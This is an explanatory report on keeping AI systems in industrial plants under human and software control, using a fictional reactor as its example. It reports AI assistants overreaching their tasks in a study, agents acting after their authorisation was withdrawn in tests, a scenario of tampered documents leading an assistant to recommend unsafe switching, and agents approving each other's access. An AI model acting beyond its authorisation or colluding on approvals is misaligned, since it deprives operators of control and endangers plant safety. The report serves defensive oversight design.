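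Level 2 may still be too coarse where several AI systems work together. It allows programs that function as a group to share an identity, so the controller might be unable to distinguish an optimiser from a maintenance agent. Level 3 requires unique identities. Every level requires log entries to include a source. Products must also establish whether a given person took a given action from level 1 upwards, but the equivalent requirement for programs applies only at level 4.

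These requirements cover what a product can do, so a plant can buy a level 3 controller and still leave every program on one shared account. The levels don't set temperature limits either, so a compliant product could let the AI system write 250 °C if an engineer had granted that permission.

### Products without override or dual approval

Dual approval requires two authorised people to approve an action before it happens. ISA gives the example of changing a setpoint in a critical industrial process, but advises against dual approval where someone must act immediately, as in an emergency shutdown. For the reactor, any setpoint above 185 °C could require two approvals, while cutting the feed would require none.

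Not all industrial software supports supervisor override or dual approval. *IEC 62443 FR*, part of the documentation for WinCC OA, a Siemens product for building SCADA systems, marks both features "Fail". The requirement numbers come from the component standard, so these verdicts apply to the software and not to any plant that uses it. The list has a separate verdict, "System", for features that the surrounding system can provide when the product can't, so "Fail" probably means that neither the product nor the surrounding system provides the feature as standard.

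None of WinCC OA's three failures would prevent it from meeting level 2 of IEC 62443, because they all concern features that begin at level 3 or 4. The third failure is on a requirement to limit how many sessions a user can have at once. The list gives "Component" as the verdict for enforcing permissions for all users, including software, so the product itself supports the feature that matters most for limiting an AI system.

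The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source Linux base for industrial products, also leaves these features to others. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2* says that supervisor override depends on the application, so the company building the final product must add it. The platform doesn't support dual approval, which its developers note is a level 4 requirement. An outside assessment that CIP summarises marks both features "NA".

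Two products are too few to show how common the gap is, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a product has either feature. A plant without dual approval in its software can require two signatures on paper. The control software will still accept the command from the first person, so the second signature prevents a mistake only if the first person waits for it. A separate program between the operator's screen and the controller could enforce the wait, if nobody can bypass it.

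### Access rules for the North American power grid

Most of this guidance is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. The North American power grid, however, has mandatory rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are unrelated to the Linux platform also abbreviated CIP. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them and, in the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They don't apply to the chemical plant, but they show how a regulator can turn an approval procedure into specific duties.

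CIP-004 deals mainly with people. Utilities must train staff, run background checks and authorise electronic access to important systems based on need, except in defined emergencies. They must check every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation record, and at least every 15 months that each account's privileges are correct and necessary. When an employee leaves, the utility must remove their remote access within 24 hours.

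The wording fits software poorly, because an AI agent can't take the training or pass a background check, and the quarterly check refers to individuals. The 15-month review covers user accounts and their privileges, which could reasonably include a service account. But a utility that followed only the rules for individuals could still have complete authorisation records for every employee without having any for its AI agent.

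CIP-010 covers changes to equipment configuration, whether made by a person or an automated system. Utilities must record each covered system's operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and must authorise and document any change to these. Installing an AI agent on a covered computer would therefore need authorisation, but a setpoint change made by that agent normally wouldn't, because setpoints aren't part of the recorded configuration.

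In March 2026, FERC approved eleven revised CIP standards, which take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revisions mainly accommodate virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several virtual computers. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-004 and CIP-010 among the standards most affected, and advises utilities to extend their access controls and configuration management to virtual machines and the interfaces that manage them. An agent with access to such an interface might be able to alter many virtual computers at once, so its account deserves at least as much scrutiny as an engineer's.

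### Can an AI system take part in a multi-person approval?

An AI system could start the approval process, check the request or supply one of the approvals. Microsoft bans agents from starting a multi-person approval. Malik and colleagues justify the ban by arguing that systems with unpredictable behaviour should never be able to authorise their own high-risk operations. That is a good reason to stop an agent from approving anything, but a request authorises nothing until people accept it.

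There are better reasons for the ban. An agent could send far more requests than people can consider, or repeat a refused request until a different approver comes on shift. And if no person has stated the need, there may be nobody who can answer the approvers' questions. But the AI system may be the first to detect that a batch needs attention. The reactor's system could draft a request and show it to the operator, who would have to adopt it before it went any further. This would put the operator's name on the request and add perhaps a minute's delay.

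Letting the AI system supply one of the two approvals is harder to defend, because ISA reserves dual approval for actions that call for very high confidence, and a program can't be held accountable if the batch goes wrong. A vendor might still claim that one person and one program meet the requirement, since ISA's standard doesn't state that both approvers must be human, and elsewhere it counts software processes as users.

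Guidance from ASD's ACSC, which is mainly for IT systems, gives AI agents a larger role in approvals. It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. A high-stakes action could therefore go ahead with only one person's approval. A plant that requires dual approval should still require two people and treat any agreement between agents as an extra check.

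Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it looks. Two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and the same inaccurate work order could mislead both. Allowing agents to approve access is particularly risky because two agents that can't raise their own limits could still approve increases for each other.

An AI system can still help by checking a request before people see it. It could compare the requested range with the safety trip at 195 °C, or find that someone has scheduled maintenance on the coolant pump for the same night. The plant could let the system put a request on hold but never count its review as one of the two approvals. The worst result of a mistake would then usually be a delay, provided that emergency actions don't go through the same check.

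The software also has to check that approvals come from different people, not just different accounts. If the supervisor's AI assistant can click "approve" in the supervisor's session, it may approve access without the supervisor's knowledge. One person with two logins could satisfy the rule alone, and so could an operator who knows a colleague's password. Requiring each approver to confirm in person, with a badge or key that software can't use, would prevent the assistant from approving access and make it harder for one person to approve twice.

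## How well people judge requests for approval

Approval protects a plant only if the approver notices when a request is bad. A supervisor who gets a request to set a temperature to 184 °C at 3 a.m. needs to know the state of the coolant, have time to check it and be willing to refuse. Most of the evidence on how well people judge such requests comes from office software and programming tools, with some from medicine and the military. There appear to be no published trials in which control-room operators receive a mixture of correct and incorrect AI advice, so the evidence about plants is indirect.

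### An experiment with an assistant that oversteps

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of controlling an AI assistant. Yan preregistered the main analyses before collecting the data. The participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry, and each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and read the user's private messages.

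One group allowed or denied each action as it came up. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions through and passed ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

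Of the 121 people who completed the study, 113 remained after Yan applied the preregistered exclusions, which concerned completion time and survey responses.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests shown | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
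| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

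Yan assigned the first 100 people to groups at random, then recruited more only for the rule-writing group, which was short of participants. The first 100 therefore give a fairer comparison than the full sample. Among the 94 who remained after exclusions, rule-writers blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people asked to approve each action (interval 9.8 to 40.2). The interval is wide because only 16 of the 94 wrote rules.

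Approving overreach in this study wasn't always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless, and someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may want it. The experiment measured whether people kept the assistant to its task, which isn't the same as whether they judged well. In a plant, keeping to the task and judging well are closer, because an operator who thinks 184 °C is fine still has no authority to accept it.

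### Why the rules blocked so little

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the assistant is about to act, and participants often approved the action at that point. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

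Private information was the clearest case. A "never" rule would have blocked both attempts to read it without stopping anything the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, so choosing "ask" was reasonable. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the task and then faced the real request under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

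Yan's exploratory analysis of approval rates can't show that writing rules made people more lenient, despite the 66.8% approval rate. The other two groups saw all seven overreach actions, but a rule-writer saw an action only if their own rule for it was "ask". Someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading bank records could write "never" and would then not be counted in the approval rate for that action.

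This filtering doesn't explain the whole gap. The rules kept 46 of the group's 245 overreach actions from reaching a participant. Even if people had refused all 46, the approval rate would have been 133 out of 245, or 54%, still above the other groups' rates. But 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, and the designs differed in when people made decisions and how many they faced. The randomised comparison supports the narrower claim that this design as a whole, with its four broad categories, let more overreach through.

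The result is weak evidence against the production manager's limits on the reactor's feed rate. The manager decided in advance to allow only 400 to 430 kg an hour, and Yan's participants rarely made their decisions in advance. The result is stronger evidence against a plant policy of "the AI system must ask before unusual changes", because that policy leaves every difficult decision to whoever is at the screen.

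Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. An operator's confidence in an approval system is therefore poor evidence that it works.

### Approval rates among programmers

Most data from real use comes from programming. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

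If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of requests, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Judging reviewers requires knowing which requests were bad, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

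The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This pattern fits approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic doesn't explain how the study chose when the dangerous command would appear, so other differences between short and long sessions may account for part of the decline.

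The 13.6% figure may be too low for people doing their own work. The testers were in a test environment with no project of their own to damage, and Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to stop asking users about each action. Even so, a few results like this would be reason to doubt an approval screen that appears a hundred times a night at a plant.

Fatigue also leads people to switch the requests off. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. South expects people to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and suggests replacing consent for each tool with broader policies. But he points out that granting a flexible agent permissions in advance conflicts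 with least privilege, because nobody yet knows which ones it will need.

### Over-reliance among trained people

People who rely too much on automated advice may follow it when it's wrong, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Both are forms of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from aviation and task monitoring, where the automated systems weren't AI. This is probably the established evidence most applicable to control rooms, since pilots also watch instruments for hours and must sometimes act fast.

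People seem to judge better when they have training and a real stake in the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. When experts did show bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason not to apply the figures from Yan's participants or Anthropic's testers directly to plant operators.

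Experts sometimes follow bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Across 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to agree with the AI system 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

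The study reports a rate of automation bias of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). But the 560 include assessments where the AI system was right or the expert was already wrong, so wrong advice couldn't have overturned a correct judgement. In the remaining assessments, the experts must have followed the wrong advice more than 7% of the time.

People also reject correct advice from AI systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public received correct and incorrect AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The study didn't measure how often people miss a problem that the AI system has also missed.

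A reactor operator who trusts the system too much may enter a dangerous setpoint, while one who has seen too many false alarms may dismiss a correct warning that unreacted material is building up. Training that only tells operators to be sceptical could make the first error less common but the second more common.

### Effort, time pressure and missing information

How a screen presents a request can affect whether people approve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many approval screens make refusing a request take more effort than approving it. If approving a request for 184 °C takes one click but refusing it requires a written explanation, the riskier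 answer is easier to give. A plant could ask for a short reason in both cases.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave way to wrong advice about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their final estimates seemed to be further from the correct value when they were under pressure. The study reports only descriptive statistics for this difference, so the effect may not be real. If it is, a plant that only counts how many bad requests its supervisors approve at busy times could miss an increase in how bad those requests are.

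Of the reasons people misjudge requests, missing information has the least direct evidence, although it may be the biggest problem in a plant. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an invented case in which an attacker tampers with documents that an electricity operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and an operator who is short of time and tired of alerts accepts it. More vigilance might not have helped, because the recommendation matched the tampered documents.

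People may review some requests more carefully than others. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which makes it easier to spot a bad idea. But people may also reject a plan because they want a different result, so the gap can't be attributed to better information alone.

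For the reactor, a useful approval screen would show the current temperature, the coolant flow and the time left in the batch beside the requested 184 °C. It should take these readings directly from the instruments, because if the AI system writes the summary and has misread the coolant flow, the supervisor will see the same wrong number that led to the request.

### When a second reviewer helps

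If two approvals are required, the second reviewer can catch bad requests that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, and a request goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%, of bad requests, so 10 out of 1,000 get through instead of 100. But if they always miss the same requests, 10% still get through, and the second review only adds delay.

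Real pairs fall somewhere between these cases. If each reviewer misses a share p of bad requests and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that the two reviewers' errors are independent, and 1 means that they always coincide. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad requests and the correlation is a fairly low 0.2, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.028, or 2.8%. That is nearly three times the 1% that two independent reviewers would miss.

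Anthropic's experiment gives a rare check on real errors, although one of its reviewers was a classifier. The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the tester approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, this gives the full picture for all 1,053 commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
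| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers' and the classifier's errors had been independent, we would expect about 100 dangerous commands to get past both, but 110 did. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands that most needed a second check. Combining the testers' refusals with the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

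If two tired reviewers each catch 13.6% of bad requests and their errors are independent, about 75% of bad requests will still get past both. Dual approval is therefore a poor remedy for fatigue, and it also doubles the number of requests people have to read.

Requiring two approvals works better when the reviewers know different things. The operator might know about a faulty sensor, while a process engineer knows how much heat the reaction gives off at 184 °C. Two supervisors who read the same AI summary are much more likely to make the same mistake. Each reviewer should also decide before seeing the other's answer, since someone who knows a colleague has approved the request may check it less carefully.

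Adding a second reviewer also blocks more good requests. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, and either can stop a request, the pair will refuse nearly 10% of them (1 − 0.95²). That may be acceptable for rare requests to set a temperature above 185 °C, but not for ordinary feed adjustments during a batch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

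- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a plant could comply by limiting what the system can do, monitoring it and keeping a way to intervene. The article requires two competent people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, with exceptions for policing and border control.

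In the critical infrastructure category, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't on this list, so the fictional reactor's optimiser wouldn't fall under this category. An AI system in a chemical plant could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law regulates.

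In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of "safety component". The term now covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's introduction, a system intended only for optimisation, user assistance or automation has no safety function. An optimiser might still qualify under the second part of the definition if its failure could endanger people.

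The regulation also postponed the requirements, which had been due to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI systems in regulated products under Annex I. For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2, 2028.

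The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompanies its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), gives examples of what the Commission would classify as high-risk. They include an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that detects anomalies in a power grid to support decisions about shutdowns. They exclude systems that forecast electricity demand or predict maintenance on a gas pipeline. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding, although national authorities are expected to follow them.

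The Commission excludes systems that warn a grid control centre of a coming outage, which is hard to reconcile with the research on automation bias. Its reasons include that such a system doesn't act by itself and that a false warning doesn't cause an outage. The Commission is right about false warnings, but the aviation research also found that people overlook problems when an automated system fails to flag them. If operators come to rely on the warnings, a missed one could matter a great deal. The Commission's better argument is that the warning is only one of several safeguards, which holds as long as operators keep using the others.

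*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes Article 14's treatment of automation bias, arguing that the Act concentrates on the providers of AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can warn operators about over-reliance, but the plant decides how many requests they get in a shift, and a warning may change little if they get a hundred.

It is also unclear how anyone will test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the reactor has an override button, but not whether anyone would press it. A plant with a training simulator could run a small trial by inserting a few bad requests into an ordinary shift and counting how many the supervisors refuse.

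### Fewer approvals, or one for every write

Yan's results offer some support for requiring approval for every write. The people who reviewed every action blocked the most overreach, and they could judge each request in context, which is difficult for someone writing a rule in advance. A rule also depends on software recognising which requests it covers. When Yan tested an AI model that sorted software tools into categories, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

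But those participants faced only 18 requests and spent about eight seconds on each, and they still approved 40% of the requests that overreached. A reactor's AI system might make a hundred small feed changes in a night. Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands after 50 requests, and operators would also have other equipment to watch.

Reducing the number of requests isn't enough by itself. People also need better information about the ones that remain. In Yan's group with model review, seven of the ten requests that people saw were overreach, and they approved 46% of those seven, a slightly higher share than people who saw all 18 actions. They spent longer on each decision, but they saw the same description of each action and had no more information to judge it with.

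For routine writes within a narrow range, a limit enforced by software is better than human approval. It will block 440 kg an hour as reliably at five in the morning as at ten the night before, and recognising that a number is too high is much easier than sorting tools into categories. The limit still needs a condition such as normal coolant flow. A person is more useful for setting that limit or judging a rare change that is hard to undo. Anthropic now lets software review most of its agent's actions, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

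For reversible actions, Yan also suggests letting the software act after a short countdown unless someone cancels. This might suit a change to the reactor's reporting schedule. It would be a bad way to raise the feed, because if the operator is dealing with another alarm, the extra material will be in the reactor before anyone cancels.

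## Checks between approval and physical effect

At 1:10 a.m. the supervisor approves a setpoint of 184 °C for the current batch, on condition that at least 40 m³ of cooling water flows through the reactor's jacket each hour. The approval covers the AI system's account, whose effective limit is otherwise 178 °C. The system then waits until 1:25 for the laboratory to pass a sample, but at 1:20 the flow drops to 31 m³ an hour. The approval is genuine and doesn't expire for hours, but acting on it has become dangerous.

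An approval can also fail to cover what the software does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults, since fixed, in three AI agent products. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, a product ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product went beyond the approval, for instance by running an approved command in a different folder. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the counts don't show how common either kind of fault is.

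### Checking the approval again at the last moment

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which software checks the approval at the point where an action takes effect. The check has five parts. The right-hand column below applies them to the reactor, although Santos-Grueiro tested the method only on software services.

| Part | What the software checks | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval still stands and covers this exact action | The supervisor hasn't withdrawn approval for 184 °C |
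| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Coolant flow is at least 40 m³ an hour |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The laboratory has passed the sample |
| Binding | The command matches the approved action | It sets this reactor's temperature to 184 °C |
| Eligibility | The process sending the command may still do so | Nobody has cancelled the AI system's work on this batch |

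All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose the supervisor approves 184 °C for batch 41 and forgets to withdraw the approval. When batch 42 starts, the supervisor approves 184 °C for that batch too, then withdraws the second approval. A badly written program might check separately for a live approval and for one that names the current batch. The first approval would pass one check and the second would pass the other, so the program would go ahead even though no live approval covers batch 42. If two people had each approved the change for batch 42 and one withdrew, the other approval would be enough, unless the plant required both.

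The check and the action also have to be one indivisible step. If the software checks the approval and writes the setpoint half a second later, the supervisor can withdraw the approval in between. Many older controllers probably can't run such a check themselves. A separate program in front of the controller could do it, as long as no command can reach the controller by another route.

The method depends on someone listing the right facts. If nobody lists coolant flow as a premise, the software will accept 184 °C with no coolant. The method also depends on accurate readings. When Santos-Grueiro fed the checking software false reports that everything was current, it passed actions that had lost their authorisation.

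### When authority expires

Checking an approval and acting on it in a single indivisible step is difficult if one computer holds the approvals and another controls the equipment. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use pass that the approval computer issues for one exact action. The pass specifies the version of the record that the action will change and has an expiry time. The computer that controls the equipment uses up the pass in the same step as it makes the change.

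The drawback is that a reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. If it lasts for a time τ, and each computer's clock is within ε of the correct time, the action can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, that is 11 seconds, even if the supervisor withdraws approval after two. The receiving computer doesn't recheck dependencies or eligibility either. For the reactor, the program next to the controller should therefore read the coolant flow itself when the command arrives.

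Shorter passes reduce this risk, but more of them expire unused. In one test, 16 workers in a single program each tried to change a different record. Almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, while nearly 99% finished within a second. When each worker ran as a separate program, about 96% finished within 100 milliseconds, so the delay came largely from the test program.

### What the tests found

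In the main behavioural test, AI agents carried out 18 office-style tasks, such as updating a ticket. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of its conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task without authorisation when no final check stopped them.

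| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

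The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, because their ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. But even among those 14, GPT went ahead without authorisation in eight and Gemma in 13. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the agent used it, and only GPT nearly always did.

No unauthorised change went through when a final check was in place, but this was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. A comparison of weaker checks is more informative. Software that reread the approval shortly before writing stopped all 15 attempts where the approval had already gone, but let through all 15 where it disappeared between the rereading and the write. The added delay averaged under a millisecond in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

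### Why withdrawing a permission doesn't undo its effect

In these tests, an action was complete as soon as the software recorded it. Changing a reactor's setpoint is also a single write, but the reactor then takes time to heat. If the controller raises its target by at most 0.5 °C a minute, going from 174 to 184 °C takes at least 20 minutes.

Suppose the coolant flow drops eight minutes after a successful check. By then the target has reached 178 °C, and the approval's main condition no longer holds. The supervisor can withdraw the approval and the administrator can disable the AI system's account, but the controller already has its instructions and will keep raising the target to 184 °C. Someone has to send a new setpoint, and even then the reactor will stay hot until the remaining coolant removes the heat. Disabling the account first could delay the correction if the AI system was the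 quickest way to send it.

For a gradual change, the check should repeat until the change is complete. Engineers also need to decide beforehand whether a failed check should hold the target at 178 °C or return it to 174 °C.

### Limits inside the controller

A plant can also set limits that apply to every command, regardless of which account sent it or who approved it. The simplest is a range check in the controller's program. INCIBE's *Secure programming techniques for PLC*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recommends that the PLC check values that operators enter on their screens. Inst Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices* recommends limits in both the PLC and the operator's screen, because a limit on the screen does not check commands that arrive by another route.

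The PLC is a good place for such checks because it receives direct feedback from the equipment. Fluchs (2021), in *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*, gives the example of a valve that closes more slowly than expected, which the PLC can detect at once. Fluchs also warns against relying on PLC code for every security problem. The code is poorly suited to identifying who sent a command, so it can enforce a maximum of 185 °C for everyone but usually can't enforce a maximum of 180 °C just for the operator.

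The reactor's controller could accept 150 to 185 °C during production and a different range during cleaning, instead of always accepting 0 to 250 °C. An AI system shouldn't be able to switch between these modes, because it could then choose its own limits.

Engineers must also decide what happens to a value outside the permitted range. Inst Tools suggests the PLC could substitute a default. If someone types 1840 instead of 184, replacing it with the nearest permitted value would change the reactor's setpoint to 185 °C, which no one requested. Keeping the current setpoint and raising an alarm is probably safer.

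Range checks miss changes that are too fast, such as a feed rate that swings between two permitted values, so the controller also needs a limit on the rate of change. Inst Tools' *#12 PLC Best Practices* recommends a related alarm for operations that take much more or less time than they physically should.

An interlock blocks or forces an action when a physical condition isn't met. For example, the reactor's PLC might reject any increase in temperature while coolant flow is below 30 m³ an hour. The supervisor's condition of 40 m³ an hour is separate and applies only to one approval for one batch. At 31 m³ an hour, the interlock would still allow an increase to 184 °C, and only the check on the approval would stop it.

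### The safety system and language models

All these limits can fail together if they rely on the same controller or sensor. To guard against this, the safety instrumented system has its own temperature sensor and shuts the reactor down at 195 °C, whatever the AI system or the supervisor has requested. NIST describes newer designs that combine the safety system with the ordinary controls, sometimes in one device. Operators of a plant with such a design need to confirm that an AI system with access to the controls can't also change the safety shutdown.

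A trip at 195 °C compares two numbers, so engineers can test it thoroughly. But a language model may give different answers to the same question. CISA and ASD's ACSC also note that AI can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology.

The wording leaves a little room for exceptions, but the guidance gives no example of one. It is harder to tell what counts as a safety decision. Choosing the trip temperature clearly counts, as does deciding that a trip was a false alarm and restarting the reactor. Explaining a trip to the operator probably doesn't, although a wrong explanation could lead to a bad restart. A sensible rule for the reactor is to let a language model add warnings but never cancel them.

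The agencies advise caution with any AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They recommend fallbacks that return the process to conventional automation or manual control. The reactor's ordinary controller could hold the last safe setpoint while the operator takes over.

### One-way data and physical keys

A one-way gateway blocks all commands from an AI system, so there is no need to judge them. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from a safety system. The gateway also blocks correct commands, however urgent they are.

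Key switches also protect the controller's program physically. The trade magazine Efficient Plant (2024) describes three common positions. Run prevents anyone from modifying the controller, either on site or over the network, while Program allows both. Remote usually lets a programmer change the controller's mode over the network, so the protection depends on software again.

The best-known example is a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, in which malware called Triton reached the plant's safety controllers. The key switch was in the Program position, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, which cites the security company Dragos. In the Run position, it would have blocked changes to the controller's program. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically went into a safe state, which led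 investigators to the malware. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware, so the plant was partly lucky.

The key switch was a sound protection, but somebody had left it in Program mode, which turned the protection off. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, told customers to remove the key and store it securely when they weren't configuring the equipment. The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in Program mode.

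Turning the key to Run protects whatever program is loaded, even a bad one. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies therefore advise plants to check the program before switching to Run. They had found altered programs in which shutdown and alarm functions no longer worked. The key also does little to prevent setpoint changes, which operators normally need to make while the controller is running. An AI system with permission to write a setpoint of 190 °C could usually do so with the key in Run.

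### A catalogue of permitted actions

Another approach is to define every permitted action before an automated system can choose it. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this for ADS-OT, which adjusts a plant's defences, such as logging and login requirements, but doesn't change process setpoints.

Each catalogue entry lists the equipment affected, the expected benefit, the side effects, the approval required, the maximum duration, how to reverse the action and what to record. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough, but "Block suspicious traffic" leaves open which traffic to block and for how long. An entry for the reactor would need the same precision, but the reversal instructions would be harder to write because lowering the setpoint doesn't restore the batch.

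An AI model trained by trial and error picks an action, a, from its estimate of the plant's condition, b. A separate safety check, Σ, then decides what happens:

- If Σ(a, b) = 1, the system carries out a.
- Otherwise, it carries out a fallback that engineers have chosen in advance.

For example, the check blocks unauthorised changes to safety systems and any action that would delay control traffic too much. Ghanem argues that the check should be simpler and more cautious than the model, and that penalising unsafe choices during training is no substitute for blocking them. That seems right, because a penalty makes an unsafe choice less likely but doesn't prevent it.

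The fallback can be to leave the defences as they are. This is reasonable for logging, but a reactor with failing coolant may get hotter if its settings stay the same. A plant using this design for process control would need a different fallback for each kind of fault.

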